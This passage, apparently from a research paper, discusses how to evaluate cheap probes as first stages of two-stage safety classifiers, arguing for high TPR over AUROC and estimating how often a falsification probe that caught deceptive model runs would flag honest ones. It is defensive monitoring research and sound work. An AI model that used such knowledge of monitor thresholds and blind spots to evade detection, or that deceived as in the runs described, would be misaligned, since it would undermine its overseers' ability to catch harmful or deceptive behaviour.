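A false alarm by the probe uses some extra computing time, but the user never notices it. The probe can therefore run at an FPR about a hundred times as high as the whole system's. In the table above, this raises the TPR of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 from 50% to 95%. The TPR at 0.1% FPR would be the wrong measure for such a probe and could lead a developer to reject one that works well as a first stage.

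The second classifier never receives a harmful request that the probe fails to pass on, so the first stage needs a high TPR above all. In an earlier two-stage design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the resulting FPR, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A developer comparing first-stage classifiers would fix the TPR and look for the lowest FPR. AUROC still isn't the right measure, because it also counts FPRs at which the first stage would pass on most of the traffic and save little computation.

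Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe might also serve as a first stage, as it caught all 37 deceptive runs at 5% FPR per turn. How much work it would save depends on the share of honest runs it flags. That share could be as high as 56% if false alarms were independent across turns, but it is probably much lower because false alarms seem to cluster. Having another language model check the flagged runs might be affordable at either rate, but having a person check them would not be if they made up half of all runs.
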